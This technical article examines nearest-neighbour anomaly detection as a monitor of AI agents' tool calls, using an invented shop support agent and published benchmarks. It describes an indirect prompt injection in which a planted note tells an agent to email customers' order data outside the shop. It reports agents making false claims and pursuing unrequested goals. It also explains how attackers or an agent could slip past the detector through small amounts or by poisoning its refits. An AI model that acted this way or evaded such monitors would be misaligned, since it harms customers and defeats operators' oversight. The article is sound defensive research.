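# Nearest-neighbour anomaly detection as a monitor of AI agents' tool calls

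## What the monitor sees and what it assumes

Nearest-neighbour anomaly detection finds unusual events by comparing each new event with a stored collection of ordinary ones. It measures the distance from the new event to its closest matches and raises an alarm when that distance is large. Security researchers have long applied the method to network and web traffic. AI agents carry out tasks by sending requests to other software. These requests resemble web traffic, and an operator could use the same detector to monitor them, but few people have tested this directly. Most published work on monitoring agents uses other methods, such as trained classifiers or a second language model that reads the record, and those results apply only in part to nearest-neighbour detection.

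### How an agent acts

A large language model produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, which are functions such as a database query or a payment, and keeps returning the results to it. Willison (2025) gives a common short definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for Claude models. The model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The application, rather than the model, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then requests another tool or stops. Each request is a tool call, each result is an observation, and the ordered record of both in one session is a trace.

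In an invented example, an online shop's customer-support agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, search the shop's help pages, issue a refund and send an email. The shop has logged 10,000 of the agent's normal calls. An ordinary session in the log might run as follows.

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | look up an order | order 5127 | one kettle, €40, delivered, paid by card |
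| 10:02:14 | search help pages | "refund damaged on arrival" | full refund within 30 days |
| 10:02:19 | issue a refund | order 5127, €40, original card | accepted |
| 10:02:23 | send an email | customer's address, text confirming the refund | sent |

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a detector that extracts rules from past traces, write the agent's choice of its next call as

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, \mathcal{T})$$

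Here $h_t$ is the history of earlier calls and observations, $G$ is the objective, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action. A monitor outside the agent can obtain the history and the new call $a_t$, but it often lacks $G$.

### What a gateway records

An operator can route every call between the agent and its tools through a piece of software called a gateway. Liu and colleagues extract each tool's input and output and the order of the calls from gateway logs, without access to the agent's internals. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, put a gateway between 19 current models and simulated versions of business products such as Salesforce and Slack. The gateway stored the full arguments of every call and marked the calls that could change data.

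Ordinary logs often hold less. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development for what AI software logs, a program should record the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. Arguments and results are optional because they may contain sensitive information. A shop that logged only the defaults would record a €40 refund to a customer's card and a €900 refund to a stranger's card as the same kind of entry. This loss is serious, because *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that detection by trained classifiers stayed weak until they could read the content of arguments and responses.

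The log needs separate fields for time and identity. For work that one agent hands to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's verified identity, the authorisation token, a timestamp and the outcome. The operator must also link the calls within each session. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents reach tools, has no session of its own, although its specification advises client software to log tool use for audit. Some calls also bypass the operator's gateway. Anthropic runs web search and code execution for Claude on its own servers, so those calls usually become visible to the operator's application only after they have finished.

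### What stays hidden

The user's intent is the largest gap in what the monitor sees. Liu and colleagues note that whoever runs the monitor often cannot see the prompts because they are confidential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that a log link each call to the task or prompt behind it. Even a log with these links does not establish what the user intended. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines a case in which the log showed a confirmation of an email under the user's account. That entry establishes that the interface logged a confirmation, but not that the user meant to send the email.

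The model's reasoning is hidden too. Many current models work through a problem in text before they act, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of a Claude model. Developers can request a summary, which the newer models omit by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which developers must opt in to receive summaries. A gateway that carries only calls and observations receives neither the raw reasoning nor the summaries.

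Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, argue that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, which makes the record of its calls a natural place to look. This holds for stolen data and misdirected payments, but less well for harm that an agent does in its answer. In one of the tasks that Sadon and colleagues built, a user asks for the status of a support ticket and tells the agent to check two Slack channels first. The researchers had planted messages there falsely claiming that someone had reopened the ticket. Sixteen of the 19 models repeated the false status, in 47 of 57 runs. The task requires only reads, so a monitor of tool calls might find nothing odd in a run whose answer was wrong.

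### One-class detection

A one-class detector learns only from normal examples and flags whatever departs from them. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) treats network anomaly detection as a one-class problem, in which the defender has data assumed to be normal and wants to recognise abnormal data that the model was not trained on. The main alternatives need examples of attacks. A signature system compares traffic with known attack patterns, and a two-class classifier trains on labelled normal and harmful cases.

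Defenders choose one-class detection largely because they have plenty of normal data and few or no confirmed attacks. After some weeks of work, the shop has its 10,000 normal calls and perhaps not one confirmed attack. *OCLEP+* (2018), which describes a one-class intrusion detector, acknowledges that learning from a single class is harder, but notes that the data are easier to obtain and that a defender can deploy the detector earlier in an application's life. Defenders also hope to catch attacks that nobody has described yet, which signatures miss. However, *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014) reports that methods without labels fail to reach the detection rates that users require in many applications, and it proposes giving the detector some labelled cases.

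The nearest-neighbour version has four steps. First, the operator represents each call as numbers, for example as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The choice of features determines what "similar" means. For each new call, the detector measures the distance to the closest calls in the reference log, the stored set of normal calls. This is the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score, where k is the number of neighbours used. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. From time to time, the operator refits the detector by adding recent normal calls, removing stale ones and resetting the threshold.

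Most of the model is the log, so the detector is easy to update. Each alarm can also show an analyst the logged calls closest to the suspicious one. If the agent tries to refund €900 to an unfamiliar card, the analyst can compare that request with the most similar refunds in the log and judge whether the difference matters.

### What an operator may want to catch

An outsider may have hijacked the agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and those instructions redirect it to the attacker's goal. For example, the shop's order records might include delivery notes written by customers, and one customer's note might tell the agent to email other people's order details to an outside address. When the agent looks up that order, it receives the note as part of the observation and follows the instruction.

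An agent can also make mistakes without being attacked. *LedgerAgent* (2026) follows a retail task from a research benchmark in which a customer returns a tablet and wants the refund on a credit card. The agent looks up the orders and offers to refund $989.70 to the customer's Mastercard. But the customer had paid with a gift card, and store policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. Faulty tools can also cause an agent to make mistakes without an attack. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical triage tool that assigns a cough to psychiatry.

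An agent may also pursue something its user did not ask for, with no attacker involved. For example, a support agent might issue unrequested refunds because satisfied customers give it better ratings. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that checks for this almost directly. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's calls so far, whether the newest call serves a goal the user never set. A nearest-neighbour detector that reads only calls cannot compare them with the request, so it gives the same refund the same score whether the cause was an injection, a mistake, a goal of the agent's own or a manager's legitimate exception. An analyst has to work out which it was.

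These failures were common in the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, where 918 of 2,304 answered runs (40%) contained a violation. Models made false claims about actions or records in 290 runs, followed planted text in 266 and sent sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249. The researchers built a temptation into every task, so the 40% figure is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

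### Before the call or after the session

A monitor can check a call before it runs. The gateway holds the request, scores it, and passes it on or blocks it. This can stop a wrong refund, but the detector has to score the call while the agent waits, without information about the agent's later actions, and a false alarm interrupts a real customer's case. The gateway in the enterprise benchmark blocked every attempted change before it took effect, though it used a fixed rule that separated reads from writes rather than an anomaly score.

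The other option is to audit the finished session, when the whole trace is available. Zavrak's classifiers and the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained both work this way. Abbasi and colleagues state that their recall therefore measures how many hijacked sessions an analyst would identify afterwards, not how much harm was prevented. How much the delay matters to the shop depends on the tool, since staff may be able to recover a refund the next morning but cannot take back customer data once it has been emailed.

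### Measures of performance

The false-positive rate is the share of normal calls that raise an alarm. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 normal calls would produce about 100 alarms. Recall is the share of harmful calls that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all calls that are harmful. When harmful calls are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is low.

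AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful call scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors. But Abbasi and colleagues stress that it does not depend on the base rate of harmful calls, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision.

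Researchers compute these figures per call or per session, and the results can differ. If each normal call independently has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, nearly 4% of normal four-call sessions will contain at least one false alarm.

### Four assumptions

The detector can work only if harmful calls lie far from normal ones. *Understanding Modern Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017) lists among the classic assumptions of its field that most traffic is normal and that malicious traffic differs from it statistically. The second assumption is less reliable for agents' tool calls. In another task from the enterprise benchmark, a customer writes on a ticket that the company has approved a 20% service credit. Staff had refused it, so an agent that confirms the credit commits a violation. In a paired version of the task, staff did approve the credit, so confirming it is correct. The two versions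 differ in a linked record, and the agent's message to the customer could be identical in both.

The log also has to cover normal behaviour. *Machine Learning Applications in Misuse and Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to determine a normal region accurately for network traffic. An agent that writes its own searches and emails can behave normally in far more ways. If no customer asked about a product recall during the shop's 10,000 logged calls, the first such request may look like an attack.

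The monitor also assumes that future calls will resemble those in the log. Drift, a change over time in what normal calls look like, can come from a new refund policy, a new season's products or a new model behind the agent. The set of tools can also change, and the Model Context Protocol provides a notification for this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors, covering rule-based, graph, sequence and language-model detectors. Three did not test the monitors under changed conditions, and the other eight did so only in a limited form.

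Finally, the monitor assumes that nobody shapes the calls or the log to get past the detector. An attacker who guesses that the shop's refunds rarely exceed €50 can ask for €40. An attacker who knows that the operator refits the detector every week on whatever raised no alarm can send slightly odd requests until odd requests count as normal. An agent with a goal of its own could adapt in the same way if it knew about the monitor. Only one of the eleven audited evaluations included attackers who adapt, and Abbasi and colleagues' own experiments assume an attacker who controls what the agent reads but does not adjust to the detector.

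## Turning a tool call into numbers

A nearest-neighbour detector can distinguish two calls only if the numbers representing them differ. If the shop encodes only the tool's name and the number of arguments, the distance between the €40 and €900 refunds is zero, and no choice of k or threshold can separate them.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, state this limit formally for semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. Let $X$ stand for the original text, $Z$ for its embedding and $Y$ for the fact that the system has to determine, which in a cache is whether a stored answer fits the new question. If $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

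$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X \mid Z)$$

The last term is the information about $Y$ that the text contains beyond what the embedding contains. A better way of comparing embeddings can use more of the information in $Z$, but it cannot recover that term. The same limit applies to a monitor, where $Y$ is whether a call is harmful.

### The unit of comparison

The operator first decides what counts as one item in the log. The smallest useful item is a single argument. Comparing each refund amount with earlier amounts would expose a €900 refund, because nothing else in the call dilutes the difference. But this misses odd combinations. The shop's agent regularly emails customers at outside addresses, and it might also email lists of orders to the warehouse. If it emails a list of orders to an outside address, the comparison would miss it, because neither the address nor the list is unusual on its own.

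Comparing whole calls can expose that combination. It cannot show whether a refund is correct, since €40 to a given card is right only if the earlier lookup returned that price and that card. To check this, the unit has to include observations. Pairing a call with its own observation also captures any text that an attacker planted in the tool's response, but that observation exists only after the call has run. A gateway that scores calls before they run can instead pair each new call with the previous observation.

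A whole trace records order, repetition and the movement of data between calls. It can reveal ten refunds in one session, or a customer list that passes from a lookup into an email. But the shop's 10,000 logged calls make up only about 2,500 four-call sessions, and sessions vary more than single calls. The operator also has to turn each trace into one list of numbers, often by averaging over its calls. If one call in a session of $n$ calls shifts by a distance $\delta$, the average shifts by $\delta/n$. In a 20-call session, a shift of 0.2 shrinks to 0.01. Taking the largest value of each number across the calls preserves more of an extreme value, and some systems use both the average and the maximum.

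### From tool names to sentence embeddings

Suppose the shop writes the arguments of the €40 refund as "order 5127, amount 40, card 4417", where 4417 identifies the customer's card. The table compares simple features of this call with those of two altered versions. A # marks the start or end of a value.

| Feature | Original refund | Card changed to 9930 | Amount changed to 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
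| Tool indicators | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Characters in the arguments | 32 | 32 | 33 |
| Digits in the arguments | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Fragments of the card number | #44, 441, 417, 17# | #99, 993, 930, 30# | #44, 441, 417, 17# |
| Fragments of the amount | #40, 40# | #40, 40# | #90, 900, 00# |

Tool indicators have one position for each of the shop's four tools, with a 1 for the tool in use. They reveal a call to a tool the agent rarely uses, but not a harmful use of a familiar one. Counts and lengths reveal large amounts of data, such as an email that contains 4,000 characters of customer records. The €900 refund barely changes them, and a different card number of the same length doesn't change them at all.

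FastText, a software library for word embeddings, learns a vector for each character fragment, typically three to six characters long, and builds a word's vector from its fragments. It can therefore represent an order number that never occurred in training. FT-ANN, a nearest-neighbour detector for web API requests, combines FastText with its own tokenizer. However, words can share fragments without being related. Card numbers 4417 and 4418 share half of their three-character fragments, although they may belong to strangers. Averaging the word vectors also discards word order, so an email from A to B gets the same vector as the same email from B to A.

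A sentence encoder is a neural network that processes the whole text together, so that the contribution of each word depends on the words around it. The encoder that Zavrak used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a text into 384 numbers. *Text-ADBench* (2025) lists feeding embeddings to an existing anomaly detector as one of three ways to use language models for this task, beside prompting and fine-tuning them. Similarity between embeddings usually means the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. For embeddings of length 1, the ordinary distance is

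$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

so a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2.

Zavrak cut each text to 512 characters before embedding it. If the shop did the same and put the body of an email before its recipient, the cut would remove the recipient from a long email.

### Harmful changes that look small

Sentence embeddings are known to represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit integers, the format of the shop's order and card numbers, the average was exactly 50%. This test demands more than a monitor needs, because the models had to reflect which number was larger, which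 doesn't matter for card numbers.

Another of their experiments is closer to the shop's problem. The researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about one shareholder, identical except for the size of the holding, which ran from 1 to 1,000. In the embeddings of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, neighbouring sentences had cosine similarities close to 1. The numbers alone were easier to tell apart. This is a reason to store a refund amount as a separate number instead of leaving it in text.

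*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on phrases such as "5 meters". The models ranked pairs of distances correctly 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. In the two models examined most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Opitz and Michail attribute much of this to shared characters. If amounts of money behave the same way, a €40 refund could be closer to a €400 refund than to a €39 refund.

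Embeddings can also understate small words that change a sentence's meaning, such as negations. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested one long sentence about research grants with one encoder. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" left a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence left 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) systematically inserted either a negation or a harmless article into Dutch and English sentences. FastText placed the negated versions closer to the originals than the versions with an added article. GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, separated the two kinds of change almost completely on short descriptions of job skills, so the choice of encoder matters.

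How embeddings handle identifiers and file paths has been measured less well. *SemanticALLI* (2026), which describes a cache inside an agent system, reports that embeddings alone would match requests for two different revenue figures, dda_revenue and ga4_revenue, so the system adds a word-level comparison to reject the match. *CogTax* (2026), a study of command-line teaching, lists as an advantage of embeddings that they give similar vectors to commands that differ only in their path, but it doesn't measure this. In a monitor, this similarity could be a defect, because the path may be the only difference between a command that reads a help page and one that reads a password file.

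*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Google, found that counts of short word sequences worked as well as two embedding models as inputs to classifiers of harmful commands. In one example, a short command and a much longer one used the same string of characters to open a remote shell for an attacker. The word-sequence model put both commands in the same class, but most of the embedding models the team tried did not, because the rest of the longer command diluted the string's effect. These classifiers learned from labelled examples, but the same dilution would also affect the distances used in nearest-neighbour detection.

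### Harmless changes that look large

Embeddings can also exaggerate differences that do not matter. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares three short stories about an injured bird. In the first, Alejandro feeds the bird. The second paraphrases the first and changes Alejandro's name to Jelani. In the third, Alejandro eats the bird. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the first story had a similarity of 0.660 to its paraphrase and 0.853 to the story with the opposite ending. In a larger test on film plots, versions that differed only in the names of people and countries had an average similarity of 0.706 under the same encoder.

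Given this result, the shop's monitor may detect a changed recipient, at least when the recipient is a name rather than a number. But an honest email to a first-time buyer also contains a new name, so it may be just as far from the logged calls. Manchanda and Shivaswamy remove names before embedding, which improves comparisons of theme. Momeni and colleagues replace IP addresses and numbers before counting word sequences. If the shop cleaned its refund calls this way, it would suppress harmless variation but also erase the card and the amount. It could keep those fields separately and use an exact check of sensitive arguments alongside the distance.

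Formatting can also create false distance. Bhandari, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability*, wrote the same tables as CSV, JSON, HTML and other formats and found that the embeddings and their nearest neighbours changed. On one benchmark, the share of searches that ranked the right table first ranged from 9% to 25% with the same encoder, depending on the format. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) found that coarse matches mostly survived a change of format, although the order of the top five results often changed. A monitor depends on the exact distance, so stable coarse matches help it only a little. The simplest remedy is to write every call in one fixed format, with the same field order, spacing and number style.

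Both errors can occur in the same system. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for business questions whose designers do not trust embeddings to distinguish a question about the first quarter of 2024 from one about the first quarter of 2025. In the same system, 7 of 54 true paraphrases fell below the similarity threshold. Lowering the threshold would admit more paraphrases but also more wrong matches.

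Comparing the texts directly avoids the information loss from embedding them. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) measure disagreement between two runs of an agent by testing whether one action implies or contradicts the other. Equivalent actions get a distance of 0, contradictory ones 1 and unclear cases 0.5. Calling the same tool with different arguments counts as a contradiction if the outcomes differ. This rule suits repeated runs of one task, but almost every refund in the shop's log has a different order number and outcome, so a routine refund and a fraudulent one could both get a distance of 1 from everything in the log.

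### Scaling and weighting

Once a call has several features, the operator has to combine them. A common weighted distance between calls $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j \left(\frac{x_j - y_j}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

where $s_j$ is the typical spread of feature $j$ in the log and $w_j$ is its weight. Without the division by $s_j$, the units decide the result. Suppose the refund tool sometimes returns a one-word confirmation and sometimes a full receipt, so that two ordinary refunds differ by 2,000 characters in the response. A €900 refund differs from a €40 refund by only 860 euros, so the harmless receipt would outweigh the fraud. If the spread is 1,000 characters for the response and €20 for the amount, scaling turns these gaps into 2 and 43.

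Irrelevant features add noise to the distance even after scaling. Zavrak's simplest feature set included a hash of the arguments, a number from 0 to 1 that changes unpredictably whenever any character changes. Two unrelated hashes differ by a third on average, while a 500-character difference in response length counts as only 0.05. The distance between two calls to the same tool on these features would therefore be mostly noise from the hash. A classifier trained on labelled attacks can learn to ignore the hash, but a plain nearest-neighbour distance always includes it.

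Weights can help if the operator knows which features matter, but they cannot fix a poor embedding. Opitz and Michail trained a model to reweight the dimensions of each embedding using the true physical distances, and the average agreement in ranking rose from 33 to 36, where 100 is perfect. The shop has no true distances for its calls, but it could alter some logged calls by swapping a card or raising an amount, reword others harmlessly, and check which group's embeddings move farther.

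### A test on agent sessions

Zavrak's study provides the most direct evidence about which features of agents' tool calls indicate an attack. Its main data came from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks such as managing calendars, files and databases. Zavrak used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks replaced a tool's arguments, its response or both.

Zavrak turned each session into a graph with a node for every call. Links connected consecutive calls, and also connected a call to any later call whose arguments repeated text from its response. One set of features contained only metadata (the tool's name, the hash of the arguments and the length of the response). The other contained sentence embeddings of the arguments and the response. Zavrak then trained several classifiers to separate normal sessions from attacked ones, and repeated each test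 with three random seeds.

| Features and classifier | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, graph network | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content, graph network | 0.891 | 0.992 |
| Content, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.975 | not reported |

In a random split, sessions of the same task can appear in both training and test data, so a classifier can score well by recognising tasks. This is easy in RAS-Eval because Fu and colleagues combined attacks on each tool in a task, which allows up to 3 attacked versions of a one-tool task and up to 63 of a three-tool task. Each task has at most eight normal runs, so a classifier that recognises a three-tool task can predict "attack" and usually be right. Keeping all sessions of a task on one side of the split prevents this, and doing so lowered the metadata classifier's AUROC by 0.258.

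XGBoost used the average and the maximum of each session's embeddings instead of the graph. It flagged 93% of attacked sessions and 7% of normal ones. Results were weaker on ATBench, a second benchmark with 2,084 tools and subtler attacks, where the best classifier reached 0.784 even though the split was easier.

In one run, a graph network using content features caught 87% of sessions with altered arguments and responses, 82% of those with only altered responses, and 37% of the 57 with only altered arguments. Zavrak suggests that substituting one value, such as a file path, may shift the embedding no more than normal variation does. A monitor that compares calls without their responses would have to rely on changes in the arguments, which were the hardest to detect in this run.

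All of these classifiers learned from labelled attacks. Their results show that the content of calls and responses contains a signal, but not that a detector could find it by measuring distance from normal sessions. XGBoost could use the labels to learn which of its 1,536 input numbers separated attacks from normal sessions, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector has no labels to guide it. Zavrak also tried pre-training a network on normal sessions alone before giving it labels, but this did not help once 5% or more of the labels were available.

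The signal may also partly reflect which language model was running. The normal sessions came from eight models, but Fu and colleagues ran the attacks only on GLM4-Flash. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) treats preferences for particular tools as a trait that differs between models, and wording may differ too. Suppose the eight models supplied equal shares of the normal sessions, and a classifier could only tell, without error, whether a session came from GLM4-Flash. It would rank every attacked session above seven eighths of the normal ones and tie it with the rest, for an AUROC of about 0.94, which is higher than the graph network's 0.891 but lower than XGBoost's 0.975.

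Zavrak checked whether the metadata identified the model behind a session. A classifier trained to pick out GLM4-Flash among the normal sessions scored 0.41, below chance, so the metadata did not identify the model. Zavrak did not run this check on the embeddings and acknowledges that they may carry a model's style. Comparing sessions within GLM4-Flash would settle the question, but the benchmark has too few normal sessions from that model.

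The attacks also share text. Fu and colleagues wrote 58 groups of attack templates for 29 tools and spread them across the 80 tasks. Training and test sessions can therefore share templates even when their tasks differ, so a classifier could have learned a test session's inserted text during training. A detector fitted only on normal sessions could not learn that text, and its score on the same data might be much lower.

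## Scoring a call by its distance from logged calls

Without labelled attacks, a nearest-neighbour detector has only distances to go on. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that represents a new call, and let $r_1(x) \le r_2(x) \le \dots \le r_n(x)$ be its distances to the $n$ calls in the reference log, from the closest to the farthest. One version of the k-NN score is the distance to the k-th closest call:

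$$s_k(x) = r_k(x)$$

The other common version is the mean distance to the closest $k$ calls:

$$\bar{s}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x)$$

Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat both as cases of a single formula:

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the mean of the $k$ distances. As $q$ grows, the largest distance counts for more, and in the limit the formula gives the distance to the k-th neighbour.

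### Distance and density

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it ignores how far each point is from the origin, which can be a mistake with raw features. If the shop recorded only the amount and the number of items, a €40 refund for one item and a €400 refund for ten would lie in the same direction from the origin, and their cosine distance would be 0.

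For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures rank the logged calls in the same order and give the same k-th neighbour. But which of two calls has the higher mean score can depend on the measure. Suppose one call has two neighbours at Euclidean distances of 0.1 and 0.7, and another has two at 0.45. The second call has the higher mean Euclidean distance (0.45 against 0.40), but the first has the higher mean cosine distance (0.125 against 0.101) because cosine distance gives more weight to the farther neighbour.

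The k-NN distance is also a rough measure of how common similar calls are. Suppose normal calls have a probability density $f$ over $d$ dimensions. A small ball of radius $r$ around $x$ has volume $V_d r^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and should contain about $n f(x) V_d r^d$ logged calls. The ball that just reaches the k-th neighbour contains $k$ of them, which gives the estimate

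$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{k}{n V_d\, r_k(x)^d}$$

A large distance therefore means a low density. In two dimensions, doubling the distance divides the estimated density by four. In 30 dimensions, increasing the distance by only 10% divides it by about 17, so a small change in the score can separate very common calls from rare ones. In both cases, the detector estimates how rare a call is, not how harmful it is.

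### What k does to rare calls and bad entries

Suppose the shop describes each call by two features and the log holds five calls. Four are ordinary refunds at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The fifth, at (6,6), is a legitimate but rare email about a product recall. The table gives the scores of three new calls.

| New call | Distance to nearest call (k = 1) | Distance to second-nearest call (k = 2) | Mean of the two |
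|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), amid the refunds | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (3, 3), unlike anything logged | 2.83 | 3.61 | 3.22 |
| (6, 6), an exact repeat of the rare email | 0 | 7.07 | 3.54 |

With k = 1, the repeat of the rare email scores 0 because it exactly matches a logged call. With k = 2, its score is the distance to the second-nearest logged call, the refund at (1,1), which is 7.07 away. This legitimate call, which the agent has made before, now scores about twice as high as a call unlike anything in the log. Using the mean of the two distances narrows the gap, but the repeated email still scores higher.

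In general, if the log holds $m$ examples of some isolated kind of work, the next example gets a low k-th-neighbour score only if $k$ is at most $m$. This favours a small k. But the same rule applies to attacks that entered the log unnoticed. If the entry at (6,6) was a theft of customer data, k = 1 gives every repeat of the theft a score of 0, while k = 2 gives it a high score. The score does not distinguish three recall emails from three unnoticed thefts. If the shop's rarest legitimate work has fewer logged examples than its most frequent unnoticed attack, no value of k gives the work a low score and the attack a high one.

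Gu and colleagues' guarantee requires $k/n$ to exceed the share of bad entries in the data. They derive this condition for the worst case, in which all the bad entries sit at the same point. If ten of the shop's 10,000 logged calls were bad, $k$ would have to be at least 11. Any isolated kind of legitimate work with ten or fewer logged examples would then score high. Bad entries scattered across the log do less damage, because fewer of them lie near a new attack.

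An agent stuck in a loop may log the same bad call ten times in one session, and those copies can make the call look normal when it is scored. The operator can guard against this by counting at most one neighbour from each session. For rare work that staff have checked, the operator can keep a separate list of approved calls instead of lowering k for every call.

Gu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the detector raises false alarms only near the edge of the region that normal cases occupy. They assume that normal and anomalous cases occupy separate regions and that normal cases become sparser towards the edge of their region, along with some milder conditions. For the shop, the edge would include its largest legitimate refunds and its most unusual customer requests. The assumption of separate regions is harder to accept for tool calls, because a correct confirmation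 of a service credit can be identical to a wrongful one.

Published choices of k vary widely. Early intrusion detectors used 1 or 10, while Gu and colleagues set k to 3% of the sample in their benchmarks. In the shop's log, 3% would be 300 calls, so a category of routine work that the agent had done only 200 times could look anomalous.

### Cluster centres and local density

An operator can shorten the comparison by sorting the logged calls into groups and storing only the average of each group. The score is then the distance to the nearest of these centres $c_1, \dots, c_m$:

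$$s(x) = \min_j \lVert x - c_j \rVert$$

Skynet, a detector that researchers have tested on recorded agent runs, uses 150 centres. In the five-call example, two centres at (0.5,0.5) and (6,6) work well, giving scores of 0 for the ordinary call, 3.54 for the strange one and 0 for the rare email. A single centre at the average of all five calls, (1.6,1.6), scores the rare email higher than the strange call, at 6.22 against 1.98. The result depends on whether the grouping gives rare work its own centre. A centre is also an average, so it may not resemble any call the agent has made. If the grouping merges two kinds of normal work, a harmful call halfway between them can score 0.

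All of these scores are also less reliable with one threshold for the whole log. Refunds have a fixed form, so ordinary refunds might lie 0.05 apart, while freely written emails might lie 0.5 apart. A fraudulent refund 0.3 from every other refund would then score lower than a routine email. A separate threshold for each tool would help, but a single tool can have both uniform and varied uses.

The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander proposed in 2000, compares the density around a call with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has four steps.

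1. For each logged call $o$, find the distance to its own k-th neighbour, $r_k(o)$.

2. Measure the "reachability distance" from the new call $x$ to each of its $k$ neighbours. This is the ordinary distance $d(x,o)$, but never less than $r_k(o)$, which stops tiny distances inside a dense group from dominating the result:

$$\text{reach}_k(x,o) = \max\{r_k(o),\, d(x,o)\}$$

3. Take the inverse of the average reachability distance over the set of neighbours $N_k(x)$. This is the local density of $x$, and the same formula gives the local density of each logged call:

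$$\text{lrd}_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \text{reach}_k(x,o)\right)^{-1}$$

4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by that of $x$:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)}$$

A value near 1 means the area around the call is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours, and a much larger value means it is much sparser. The fraudulent refund would score about 0.3/0.05 = 6, while the routine email would score about 1.

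LOF still scores a repeat of the rare email as more anomalous than the strange call. In the five-call example, with k = 2 and only two neighbours kept when several tie, the ordinary call scores 1.00, the strange call 3.22 and the repeated email 4.22. One of the email's two neighbours is a refund in a dense group, and the email looks isolated by comparison. Duplicates in the log can also distort the scores. If the log holds more than k identical copies of a help-page search, their local density is infinite, and a search that differs by one letter can get an infinite score. The shop would have to merge duplicates or set a minimum distance before using LOF.

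### Early tests on programs and networks

Liao and Vemuri tested a k-NN detector in 2002 on system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. They described each run of a program by 50 numbers based on how often it used each of 50 system calls. This discarded the calls' order and arguments. The log held 606 program runs from four simulated days without attacks. The detector averaged a new run's similarity to the k most similar logged runs and raised an alarm if the average was too low. It immediately accepted any run whose frequencies exactly matched those of a logged run. This rule protects rare legitimate work, but it also lets through repeats of any attack already in the log.

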